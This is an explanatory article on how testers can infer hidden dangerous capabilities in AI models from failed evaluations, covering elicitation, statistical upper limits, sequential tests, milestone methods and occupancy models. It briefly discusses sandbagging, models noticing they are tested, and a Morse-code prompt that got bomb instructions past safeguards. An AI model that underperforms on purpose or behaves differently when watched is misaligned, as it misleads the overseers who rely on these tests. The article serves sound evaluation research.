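# Inferring hidden dangerous capabilities of AI models when tests catch them only some of the time

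## Why a failed test does not show that a capability is missing

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors run them, often before a model's release. Success is fairly strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because a model may manage a task only rarely, or only with certain tools, prompts or amounts of computing power. This is why there is interest in estimating how likely a model is to have a capability that no test has yet found.

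Mathematics offers a harmless example. Suppose a language model tries one hard problem twenty times with a Python interpreter and solves it once, but never solves it without the interpreter. A tester who left the interpreter out would see only failures, and so, probably, would one who included it but stopped after five tries. Either tester could record the results accurately and still wrongly conclude that the model can't solve the problem. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a similar real result. Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten extra times on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and in one of those runs the model solved a problem that no model had solved before.

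### What hangs on a negative result

Developers and regulators use these tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a level of danger that calls for further safeguards or a delay. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference, notes that both regulation and companies' own commitments base release decisions on such assessments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan, in which in-depth evaluation follows if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The in-depth stage includes fine-tuning, tool use and careful prompting. If the preliminary tests find nothing, testing can therefore end before anyone has tried the methods most likely to reveal a capability they missed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. As the Future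 of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that keep underestimation low and match what potential misusers could do.

An inconclusive test result already has different consequences from a negative one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The distinction may become more important, because in September 2026 more than 20 world leaders called for mandatory testing before release, and for states to consider an institution that would convene them when a model crosses a capability threshold, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier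 AI safeguards*.

### Capability, propensity and expression

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Expression is what the system did on a particular run. Testers observe only expression and have to infer capability and propensity from it.

A model that can write working attack code but almost always refuses has the capability and a low propensity to use it. Its test results may look the same as those of a model that cannot write the code. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists this confusion as a common fault of propensity tests, which mix up propensity with capability, or with refusal mechanisms, when the test situations differ in difficulty. The paper treats a capability as a property that explains and predicts success across tasks, so more of it should never hurt performance,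 while a propensity such as risk aversion can cause failure by being too strong or too weak.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability only if its average performance stays clearly above a baseline, even after small changes of wording. That standard seems right for someone choosing a model to rely on, but too strict for dangerous capabilities, at least where an attacker can easily check the result. Someone who wants a working software exploit can throw away nineteen broken ones and keep the twentieth. Reliability matters again when each failed attempt takes a lot of time or money, or when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. For safety purposes, it is therefore more useful to define a capability as something a model can do under some condition that a user could bring about, however rarely it succeeds. The capability is latent if the model has it but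 has not shown it in the tests on record.

### Elicitation, and why its results transfer poorly

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to standardise it in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes such experiments as ways to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. Testers may write prompts that encourage the model to split a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, or pick the best of several answers. They may also put the model in a scaffold (software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps) or have several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research in which these techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

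AISI's protocol is a checklist that starts with establishing a baseline, choosing the type of analysis and running a pilot study. Researchers then look for gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try prompting techniques that might help. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues do not repeat techniques that failed. AISI also relates the effort to the attacker in question, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group can run a model under different conditions.

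Even so, AISI calls current methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger computing budgets than usual. Letting a model submit repeated answers helped on every benchmark where it was studied, but other methods helped less consistently. Telling the model whether its answer was correct helped most on a set of expert-level exam questions and a set of software tasks. Spreading the budget over several separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model acts in a persistent environment.

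The likely explanation is that each technique removes a particular obstacle, and models and tasks have different obstacles. Feedback helps if the model can use it to search for a better answer. A longer run helps if the model can check its work along the way, for instance by running code. Newer models also reached higher performance at large budgets, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may lead testers to underestimate this year's. If a method that worked on the previous model fails on the new one, a tester therefore cannot conclude that the capability is missing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration.

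The opposite risk is that testers tune their prompts to the test items. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another.

### Four causes of a recorded absence

A recorded absence is a test result with no success in it. Going back to the mathematics problem, it can come about in four ways:

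- The capability is absent. No tool, prompt or budget that a user could supply would have led this model to the solution.
- An enabling condition was missing. An enabling condition is a feature of the model or of the test that makes a capability more likely to be present or to show. Here the model needed the interpreter and did not have it.
- Chance went the other way. The interpreter was there, and the tester happened to see some of the nineteen failures.
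- The model underperformed. It had what it needed, but something kept its output below its ability, such as a refusal or a faulty installation.

Bad luck is the easiest of these to investigate, because the tester can repeat the test unchanged. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 85 of 290 problems in a single run and 134 at least once in 32 runs. The extra 49 would have counted as failures in a one-run test. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but together they solved eight different ones.

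Even many repeated attempts may not distinguish a zero chance of success from a tiny one. Epoch AI drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems were close to being solved, though GPT-5 could still have a tiny chance of solving them. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem on which a model gets each step right half the time. The model would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

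To find out whether a model failed because some condition was missing, the tester has to change that condition and keep the model and task fixed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* did this with the budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million. These are good comparisons because little else changed. Epoch AI's evidence about tools is weaker because it compares different systems. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that nothing else in the collection solved. It was the only one with web search, which is the obvious explanation, but the result does not isolate the effect of search.

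Sometimes the missing condition is another skill. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, tests for this by running a task unchanged, with correct answers to its prerequisite steps supplied, and with corrupted answers supplied. If the model succeeds only when given the correct answers, the fault lay in the earlier steps. Similarly, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks. McFadyen and colleagues add that a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated ranges. That does not prove the earlier version could have done so, but plans based on its failure would soon have been out of date.

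Underperformance is harder to identify. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to read the transcripts of failed runs for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, and to compare scores with the developer's own, since a provider may serve a degraded copy of a model, such as one whose internal numbers are stored at lower precision. Neither check does much to detect a model that behaves differently because the input looks like a test. Some models remark on being tested, but a model that says nothing may still have noticed, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers call deliberate or strategic underperformance in a test sandbagging, which excludes accidents such as a faulty installation. They study it by training models to hide abilities that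 the experimenters know about.

Underperformance and a missing condition can overlap. For example, if a reworded prompt gets past a refusal, the original failure could count as either. The label matters little if the tester has tried the rewording, but the failure remains ambiguous if nobody has.

No direct evidence shows that a model lacks a capability. The case for absence grows stronger as other explanations for a failed test become less plausible, and it requires some evidence that the test would have caught the capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues for getting that evidence from a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model that certainly has the capability and measuring how often the procedure elicits it. According to the paper, almost no evaluations report that rate, and without it nobody can tell how strongly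 a failed test supports absence. The argument is persuasive, but a control has weaknesses. If the target model reacts to signs of testing and the reference model does not, the control overstates how well the test works on the target. There is also no reference model for a capability that no model has yet shown.

### Conditions in the model and conditions in the situation

To succeed at a task, a model needs the relevant knowledge and the component skills that the task combines. Most of the knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, on web-scale data. Bengio and colleagues find that more computing power in pretraining still improves capabilities. Success also depends on the test conditions, chiefly the tools, the prompt, the number of attempts and the computing budget. For example, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* sets a default budget of $300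 per problem, so a failure there shows only that the model did not solve the problem within that budget.

Prompts can affect results in ways that testers do not foresee. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. Computing budgets distort results more predictably. AISI finds that the computing a task needs grows with the time it would take a skilled person, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Failing a long task under a tight budget is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. But more computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn, though, that limits on time or the number of turns can create an artificial plateau.

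The lack of a good scaffold or a large budget may not protect anyone for long. Once a model is released, other people can build better scaffolds for it, and falling prices let them afford larger budgets, without any change to the model. Missing knowledge seems to be a more lasting barrier, though tools can sometimes make up for it. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

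Nobody can test every combination of tool, prompt and budget. The *Singapore Consensus* states that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It calls for more reliable elicitation and for ways of "cheaply inferring the existence of rare or suppressed system capabilities" that are hard to bring out in the laboratory. One way to infer such a capability is to look at its enabling conditions. If a model has the relevant knowledge and each component skill, and every failed run lacked a tool the task needs, a tester has some reason to expect the capability before anyone has seen it.

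## What a run of failures can prove

No run of failures can show that a model's success rate is zero, but testers can calculate how high the rate could still be.

Suppose a model has the same chance of success on every attempt at a task, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another. The chance of n failures in a row is then:

(1 − rate)^n

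A model with a 10% success rate will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, since 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a record of experiments with small coding agents, applies this reasoning to its own results. One agent failed 83 of 128 programming tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then made another eight runs at each of those 83 tasks and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The modifications may not explain these successes, because a few would also be expected if the original agent could already solve some of the tasks occasionally.

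Testers can set an upper limit on the success rate by finding the rate at which the observed run of failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring, the conventional threshold for a surprising result. The chance of n failures in n attempts is (1 − rate)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 failures in 100 attempts, the limit is about 3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which approximates the limit as 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The shortcut is less accurate when n is small. For eight failures, it gives 37.5%, while the exact limit is 31%.

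The 95% in "95% upper limit" describes the method. If testers used it on many models, the limit would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The chance that a particular model's true rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the model had the capability.

If the success rate is at the 3% limit, another 100 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. The same holds for a run of any length, because the limit is the success rate at which that many attempts would all fail 5% of the time. A run of failures therefore cannot rule out that an attacker with as many attempts as the tester would nearly always succeed at least once. For an attacker with 100 attempts to have no more than a 1% chance of success, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.01%, and it takes roughly 30,000 attempts without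 a success to establish that.

### Testing against a threshold

An upper limit is more useful if someone has decided in advance which rates are acceptable. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns this into a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers choose a threshold and start by assuming that the model's true success rate is at or above it. They can reject this assumption only if the model succeeded so rarely that the result would be unlikely even for a model exactly at the threshold.

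For example, if the threshold and the permitted chance of wrongly clearing a model are both 5%, a tester who requires every attempt to fail needs 59 attempts, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. But a model with a true rate of 1%, which is below the threshold, would succeed at least once in 59 attempts 45% of the time and so would not be cleared. If the tester instead makes 93 attempts and allows one success, the chance of wrongly clearing a 5% model is also just under 5%, but the 1% model now passes 76% of the time instead of 55%. Statisticians call this chance of correctly clearing a model the power of the test.

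Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative results had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them. The models may still not have had the capabilities in question. The finding depends on the threshold that each policy claim is taken to imply, and people could reasonably disagree about this where the policy gives no number.

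They also propose a sequential version, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. It uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each attempt, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be at an acceptable success rate with how probable they would be at the threshold rate, and stops once the ratio is large enough. With an acceptable rate of 1% and a threshold of 5%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so one success cancels out about 39 failures. Stopping at a ratio of 20 keeps the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 5% success rate to at most 5%, and an unbroken run of failures reaches that ratio after 73 attempts. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 124 to give a model with a 1% success rate at least an 80% chance of passing.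 The saving matters most when a single attempt takes an agent many hours.

The stopping rule has to be part of the design, because a tester who runs an ordinary fixed test, checks the results every few attempts and stops when they look good will clear too many models. Testing for many capabilities at once causes a similar problem, because each test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two standard corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a 5% threshold, the tester needs 104 clean attempts for each capability instead of 59.

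Engineers who validate automated cars use Wald's test too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that the test limits how often a system at the threshold or worse would pass by chance, but a pass does not show how good the system is. If most systems that developers submit are bad, many of those that pass may be bad as well. This applies equally to AI models.

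### How much a clean result should change one's mind

Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence differently. Instead of asking whether a result crosses a line, she asks how much it should shift the odds between two hypotheses about the model. One hypothesis is that the model produces harmful output at an elevated rate, and the other is that it does so at an acceptable rate. If none of n prompts produces harm, the likelihood ratio is:

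[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result provided no evidence, and a ratio near 0 means it was strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of a popular benchmark called AdvBench, and compares a harm rate of 0.001 with one of 0.0005. A model with the higher rate would produce 520 clean results in a row 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. Dividing 0.59 by 0.77 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

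What Kaur calls the evidential ceiling is the most that any one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For a clean result and a low rate, the number of prompts one needs is approximately:

n ≈ −ln(τ) / [elevated rate × (1 − r)]

Here τ is the likelihood ratio the tester wants to reach, and r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. If the elevated rate is 1% and r is one half, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds and 458 are enough to cut them tenfold. Existing benchmarks are large enough for this. But if the largest feasible test has 100,000 independent trials, the formula gives a boundary rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ when τ and r are both one half. If the elevated rate is lower than that, even 100,000 clean trials will not halve the odds. Kaur argues that if a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, larger benchmarks will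 not settle the matter and developers will need some other kind of evidence. She does not claim that any particular danger is this rare.

The exact boundary depends on which rates are compared. Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate, but someone looking for a hidden capability may want to compare it with zero. Then r is zero, and the boundary falls by half, to about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The 520 prompts would give a likelihood ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77. This helps a little, but not nearly enough to make very rare successes detectable.

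How strong the evidence should be depends on the stakes. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, Kaur's formula requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur shows that when the question is about rates, a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single observed harm. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as much evidence, because a model with the elevated rate should have produced about five harmful outputs. When the question is about capability, however, one reproduced success is close to decisive. Kaur adds that a clean result tells us almost nothing about whether a model is capable, whatever the number of trials. That seems too strong. It is true if a capable model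 would average far less than one success across the trials, but if a capable model would usually succeed, repeated failure is good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Kaur's most useful advice for testers is to look for procedures that distinguish well between dangerous and acceptable models. A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough. If a campaign by expert attackers succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a failed campaign lowers the odds of danger by a factor of nine. In the AdvBench example, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to lower them as much. Suppose the campaign still succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models but also 85% of the time against acceptable ones, perhaps because the grader accepts instructions that look convincing but would not work. A failure then lowers the odds by a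 factor of only 1.5, and five such failures lower them less than one failure of the first campaign. These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers can estimate the success rate on dangerous models from a positive control, if they have one, but they also need to know how often the procedure reports success on an acceptable model.

### Estimating success on long tasks from their parts

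Some dangerous tasks have many steps, and an agent may complete all of them so rarely that repeating the whole task is hopeless. If an agent has a 20% chance at each of five steps, it will finish about once in 3,000 runs. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method to deal with this. The tester divides the task into milestones, starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and measures how often it gets to the next. Multiplying the results gives an estimate for the whole task:

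P(whole task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps)

In the five-step example, the agent would probably succeed in about ten of 50 runs at each step. The tester could then use these 250 short runs to estimate that the agent has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of completing the whole task, without ever seeing it do so.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked this method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough to measure their success rate directly. The tasks involved running Python code, using a computer terminal and solving logic and mathematics problems, and the agents mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each task, the researchers compared the success rate in 100 complete runs with an estimate from 100 runs per milestone. When they counted only runs that passed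 every milestone in the planned order as successes, the true rate fell outside the estimate's confidence interval for just one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

This happened because agents found other routes. The milestone method estimates the chance of completing the task in the way the tester had in mind, which is only part of the chance of completing it at all. This tends to make its estimates too low, which is the wrong direction for a danger assessment. Højmark and colleagues had picked tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, which should favour the method, so the bias may well be worse on open-ended tasks such as breaking into a network. Their evidence comes from ten modest tasks and older models, so we can't infer from it how large the error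 would be today, but the same explanation applies to newer models.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks on which the agent could not pass even the separate milestones. The model proposes several possible next actions, the tester ranks them by the probability the model gave them, and a human expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/[i(i + 1)]. This factor is one half even when the expert takes the model's top choice, so on a task with ten choices the estimate could never exceed 1 in 1,024, even for a model that would get everything right without help. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little correlation with the true success rates and were too low on every task.

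AISI uses a more cautious variant of the milestone method in RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. AISI tests component tasks but does not multiply the results. It argues only that a model that cannot do all of the components probably cannot do the whole, given AISI's account of what the whole requires. It does not claim that success on every component would prove the overall capability. This avoids false precision, but the argument still fails if a model could replicate by a route AISI did not think of.

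### What a clean sheet certifies

Sometimes the agent fails every run at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call such a record a clean sheet and ask what it implies about an agent that can keep trying. Their answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

They use a result from Phuong and colleagues, who gave two of Google's models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both models failed ten times out of ten at each milestone. Suppose we want 97.5% confidence that an agent's chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results give us that confidence for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they do so for only 10 attempts.

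Forty failures cannot rule out a chance of about 8.8% at each milestone, because an agent with that chance would fail 40 times in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.912^40). An agent that loses everything with each failure has to pass all four milestones in a row, which has a chance of 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. An unbroken run of four could begin at 166 points within 169 attempts, so the agent's chance of completing one is about 166 times 6 in 100,000, or 1%.

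An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in total, however many failures come between them. Ten attempts contain 210 possible sets of four. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, which is over the limit. After 169 attempts, the agent would almost certainly have finished. The same forty failures are therefore compatible with a risk of 1% or nearly 100% over 169 attempts, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress, which the test results do not show.

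Real tasks fall between these extremes. An intruder who loses access to a network after every mistake is close to full reset. One who can save a stolen password and try the next step again tomorrow is closer to keeping all progress. Since an agent can save most of what it does on a computer, the lower figure seems the safer default unless we have a specific reason to expect resets. Demonstrating safety takes many more test runs when the agent keeps its progress. For a four-milestone task and a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that certifying a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,200 failed test runs with full reset and about 16 million if progress is kept.

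All of these figures assume that the agent is at least as likely to succeed from a prepared state as from any state it would reach by itself, and the test cannot check this. The assumption could be false if a prepared state leaves out notes or partial work that would have helped the agent later, or if the agent learns from its mistakes, so that its hundredth attempt is better than its tenth. Prepared states can also err in the other direction, since a human expert may leave things tidier than the agent would, which makes the certificate too cautious. The calculation also excludes skipped milestones and alternative routes, both of which Højmark and colleagues found in practice. So neither "169 attempts" nor even "10 attempts" can be taken as a safe allowance for a real system. The more reliable lesson is that a tester who reports no successes should also report what the agent loses when it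 fails.

### Attempts that fail together

Everything so far has relied on some form of independence, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how wrong an estimate can be without it. In their example, 5% of an agent's campaigns begin under some lucky condition, such as a badly configured server, that makes every step succeed. In the other 95%, every step fails. Someone who tests two steps separately, with a fresh start each time, will see each succeed 5% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 0.25% for the whole task, but the true figure is 5%, because the steps succeed or fail together.

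Repeated testing has the same problem when several attempts share a prompt. Suppose a tester tries each of ten prompts ten times, and all 100 attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. But if success depends only on the wording, so that each prompt either always works or never does, the tester has made only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 26%. Even if 10% of all such prompts worked, this test would produce 100 failures about 35% of the time.

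Repeating a prompt is still useful. If nothing carries over from one attempt to the next, 100 failures on the same prompt support an upper limit of 3% on the success rate for that prompt, with that set of tools and that budget, but they provide very little evidence about other prompts. Independence becomes doubtful when the tester tries a few test conditions many times each and then draws a conclusion about a whole range of conditions.

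A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures this correlation for AI agents run in different configurations on two astronomy tasks. Differences between configurations account for 33% of the variation in scores on one task and 29% on the other. If the correlation were 0.3 in the example above, the 100 attempts would be worth about 27 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 3% to roughly 10%. This is only a rough guide, because the correlation comes from scores on other tasks and partly reflects whether the agent made a genuine attempt at all. Among runs with a genuine attempt, the 29% figure fell to 7%.

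Kaur describes a case from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four of them led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. About half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so responses to the same prompt were neither identical nor independent. Users receive one response at a time, so the harm rate per response matters to them, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

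When failures cluster, it also matters how testers divide up their attempts. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested whether agents cause irreversible damage, such as destroying data, while they carry out ordinary work. It tested behaviour rather than ability, but the statistics are the same. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one of 20 tasks. A single run of that task would miss the damage 84% of the time, so an auditor who ran each task once would usually find nothing. Twenty independent runs of that task would miss the damage only about 3% of the time, but the auditor would first have to know which task it was.

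### Zeros without denominators

These calculations are possible only if the developer says how many attempts it made. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results in eight developers' public documents, dated between January 2025 and August 2026, and selected one claim for each developer. Three of the eight claims came with a count. The table's last column applies the formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) to those counts. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it treats the challenges as a random sample of similar challenges, which is a generous assumption.

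| Developer and model | Reported result | What one observation is | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | one run at a single task involving AlphaFold, a protein-structure program | 26% of runs |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | one reverse-engineering challenge, with 30 tries | 53% of challenges |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | one hacking challenge, with 5 to 30 tries | 21% of challenges |

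Anthropic's result supports different upper limits depending on the unit chosen. Thirty failures on one challenge give an upper limit of about 10% for the chance of success on a single try at that challenge. If all 120 tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the limit would be about 2.5%. But failing all four challenges doesn't rule out that the model could solve half of all challenges of this type within 30 tries each.

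For four other developers, the selected claim did not give the number of trials. Amazon reported that Nova Premier stayed within its safety thresholds, xAI that Grok 4 performed below professional level, and Meta that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic risks. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini, but without a count or a rounding rule, that could mean no defects or very few. Singh found no suitable document from the eighth developer, Mistral, among the 50 news posts in the search.

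The audit is small. Where possible, Singh chose the earliest document with a count and a low result, so the findings do not show how common such reporting is. A developer that omitted the denominator from one claim may have given it elsewhere. But other reviews found similar gaps. Kaur examined nine public disclosures from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information about correlation needed to interpret such a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers' reports on outside evaluations are also inconsistent and often include little detail about methods.

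A developer could easily fix this, because it already knows how many attempts it made, how many distinct tasks and prompts they covered, and what it counted as a success. If it published that information, outsiders could work out the limits themselves.

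## Separating presence from detection: a model borrowed from wildlife surveys

Even with a complete count of failed attempts, a tester can only put an upper limit on a model's success rate. People who decide on safeguards probably also want to know how likely the model is to have the capability at all. Ecologists have a similar problem with animals. If a volunteer listens beside a pond for three minutes after sunset and hears no toads, the pond may have none, or the toads may be quiet that evening. Ecologists can estimate how many of the silent ponds have toads, and the same reasoning can apply to AI models that fail a test.

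### Toads that nobody heard

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, set out the method, which ecologists now call the site-occupancy model. It separates two kinds of chance. A site is occupied with probability ψ (the Greek letter psi). At an occupied site, each visit detects the species with probability p, and at an empty site no visit does. If z is 1 for an occupied site and 0 for an empty one, then:

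P(z = 1) = ψ

P(detection on one visit) = z × p

To estimate ψ and p, ecologists work out how probable the survey's actual records would be for each pair of values. Suppose observers visit a pond five times and hear toads on the second and fourth visits. The pond must be occupied, so the probability of this record is:

ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

Five silent visits can come about in two ways. Either the pond is occupied and the observers missed the toads every time, or it is empty:

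ψ(1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying these terms over all the sites gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the values of ψ and p that make it largest.

This doesn't work if observers visit each site only once, because the data then depend only on the product of ψ and p. Suppose they visit 100 ponds once and hear toads at 24. Perhaps 30 ponds are occupied and a visit detects the toads 80% of the time, or perhaps 80 ponds are occupied and a visit detects them 30% of the time. A second visit to each pond would help distinguish these cases. In the first case, we should expect to hear toads on both visits at about 19 ponds and on only one visit at about 10. In the second, the numbers would be about 7 and 34. We can estimate p from how often detections repeat at the same site, and then use p to estimate how many occupied sites the observers missed.

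MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at 29 wetland sites around Washington and Baltimore. The volunteers visited each site about nine times on average and heard American toads at 10 of them, or 34%. Using the model, the researchers estimated that toads occupied 49% of the sites, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been a third or two thirds. The volunteers heard spring peepers, a small frog, at 83% of sites, and the estimate was barely higher, at 85%.

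Nobody knows how many of those ponds really had toads, so simulations, where the true number is known, are a better check. *Occupancy models in R*, a tutorial (Nicvert, 2026), simulates 100 sites, of which 73 are occupied. With about three visits per site and a detection probability of 0.4, the simulated observers find the species at only 51 sites. The fitted model estimates occupancy at 74%.

Both probabilities can depend on measured features, or covariates. The usual way is to let a feature x shift the log odds:

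ln[ψ / (1 − ψ)] = b₀ + b₁x

A similar equation can describe p. For the peepers, MacKenzie and colleagues let ψ depend on the type of wetland and p on the air temperature during the visit. Including temperature greatly improved the fit. Features that affect p can change between visits, but those that affect ψ have to stay the same throughout the survey.

The method is less reliable when detection is rare. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, estimates of ψ were reasonable with five or more visits if p was at least 0.3. At lower values of p, the estimate sometimes went to 1, with a standard error so small that it looked precise. They advise caution about estimates near 1 when p is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven visits. A dangerous capability that shows up once in twenty attempts has a p of only 0.05.

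### From ponds to prompts

MacKenzie and colleagues designed this model for wildlife, and its performance on frogs does not show that it would do as well on language models. Still, each term has a fairly natural counterpart in AI testing.

| Wildlife survey | Tests of an AI model |
|---|---|
| Site | Test condition: one combination of task, prompt style, tools, scaffold and budget |
| Visit | One attempt under that condition |
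| Species present (z = 1) | The capability exists under that condition |
| Occupancy probability, ψ | Presence probability, ψ |
| Chance of detection per visit, p | Detection probability, p: the chance that one attempt shows the capability, given that it is present |
| Habitat, which affects ψ | Enabling conditions, such as a Python interpreter or a component skill |
| Weather, which affects p | Anything that varies between attempts, such as small changes of wording |
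| No detection on any visit | Recorded absence |

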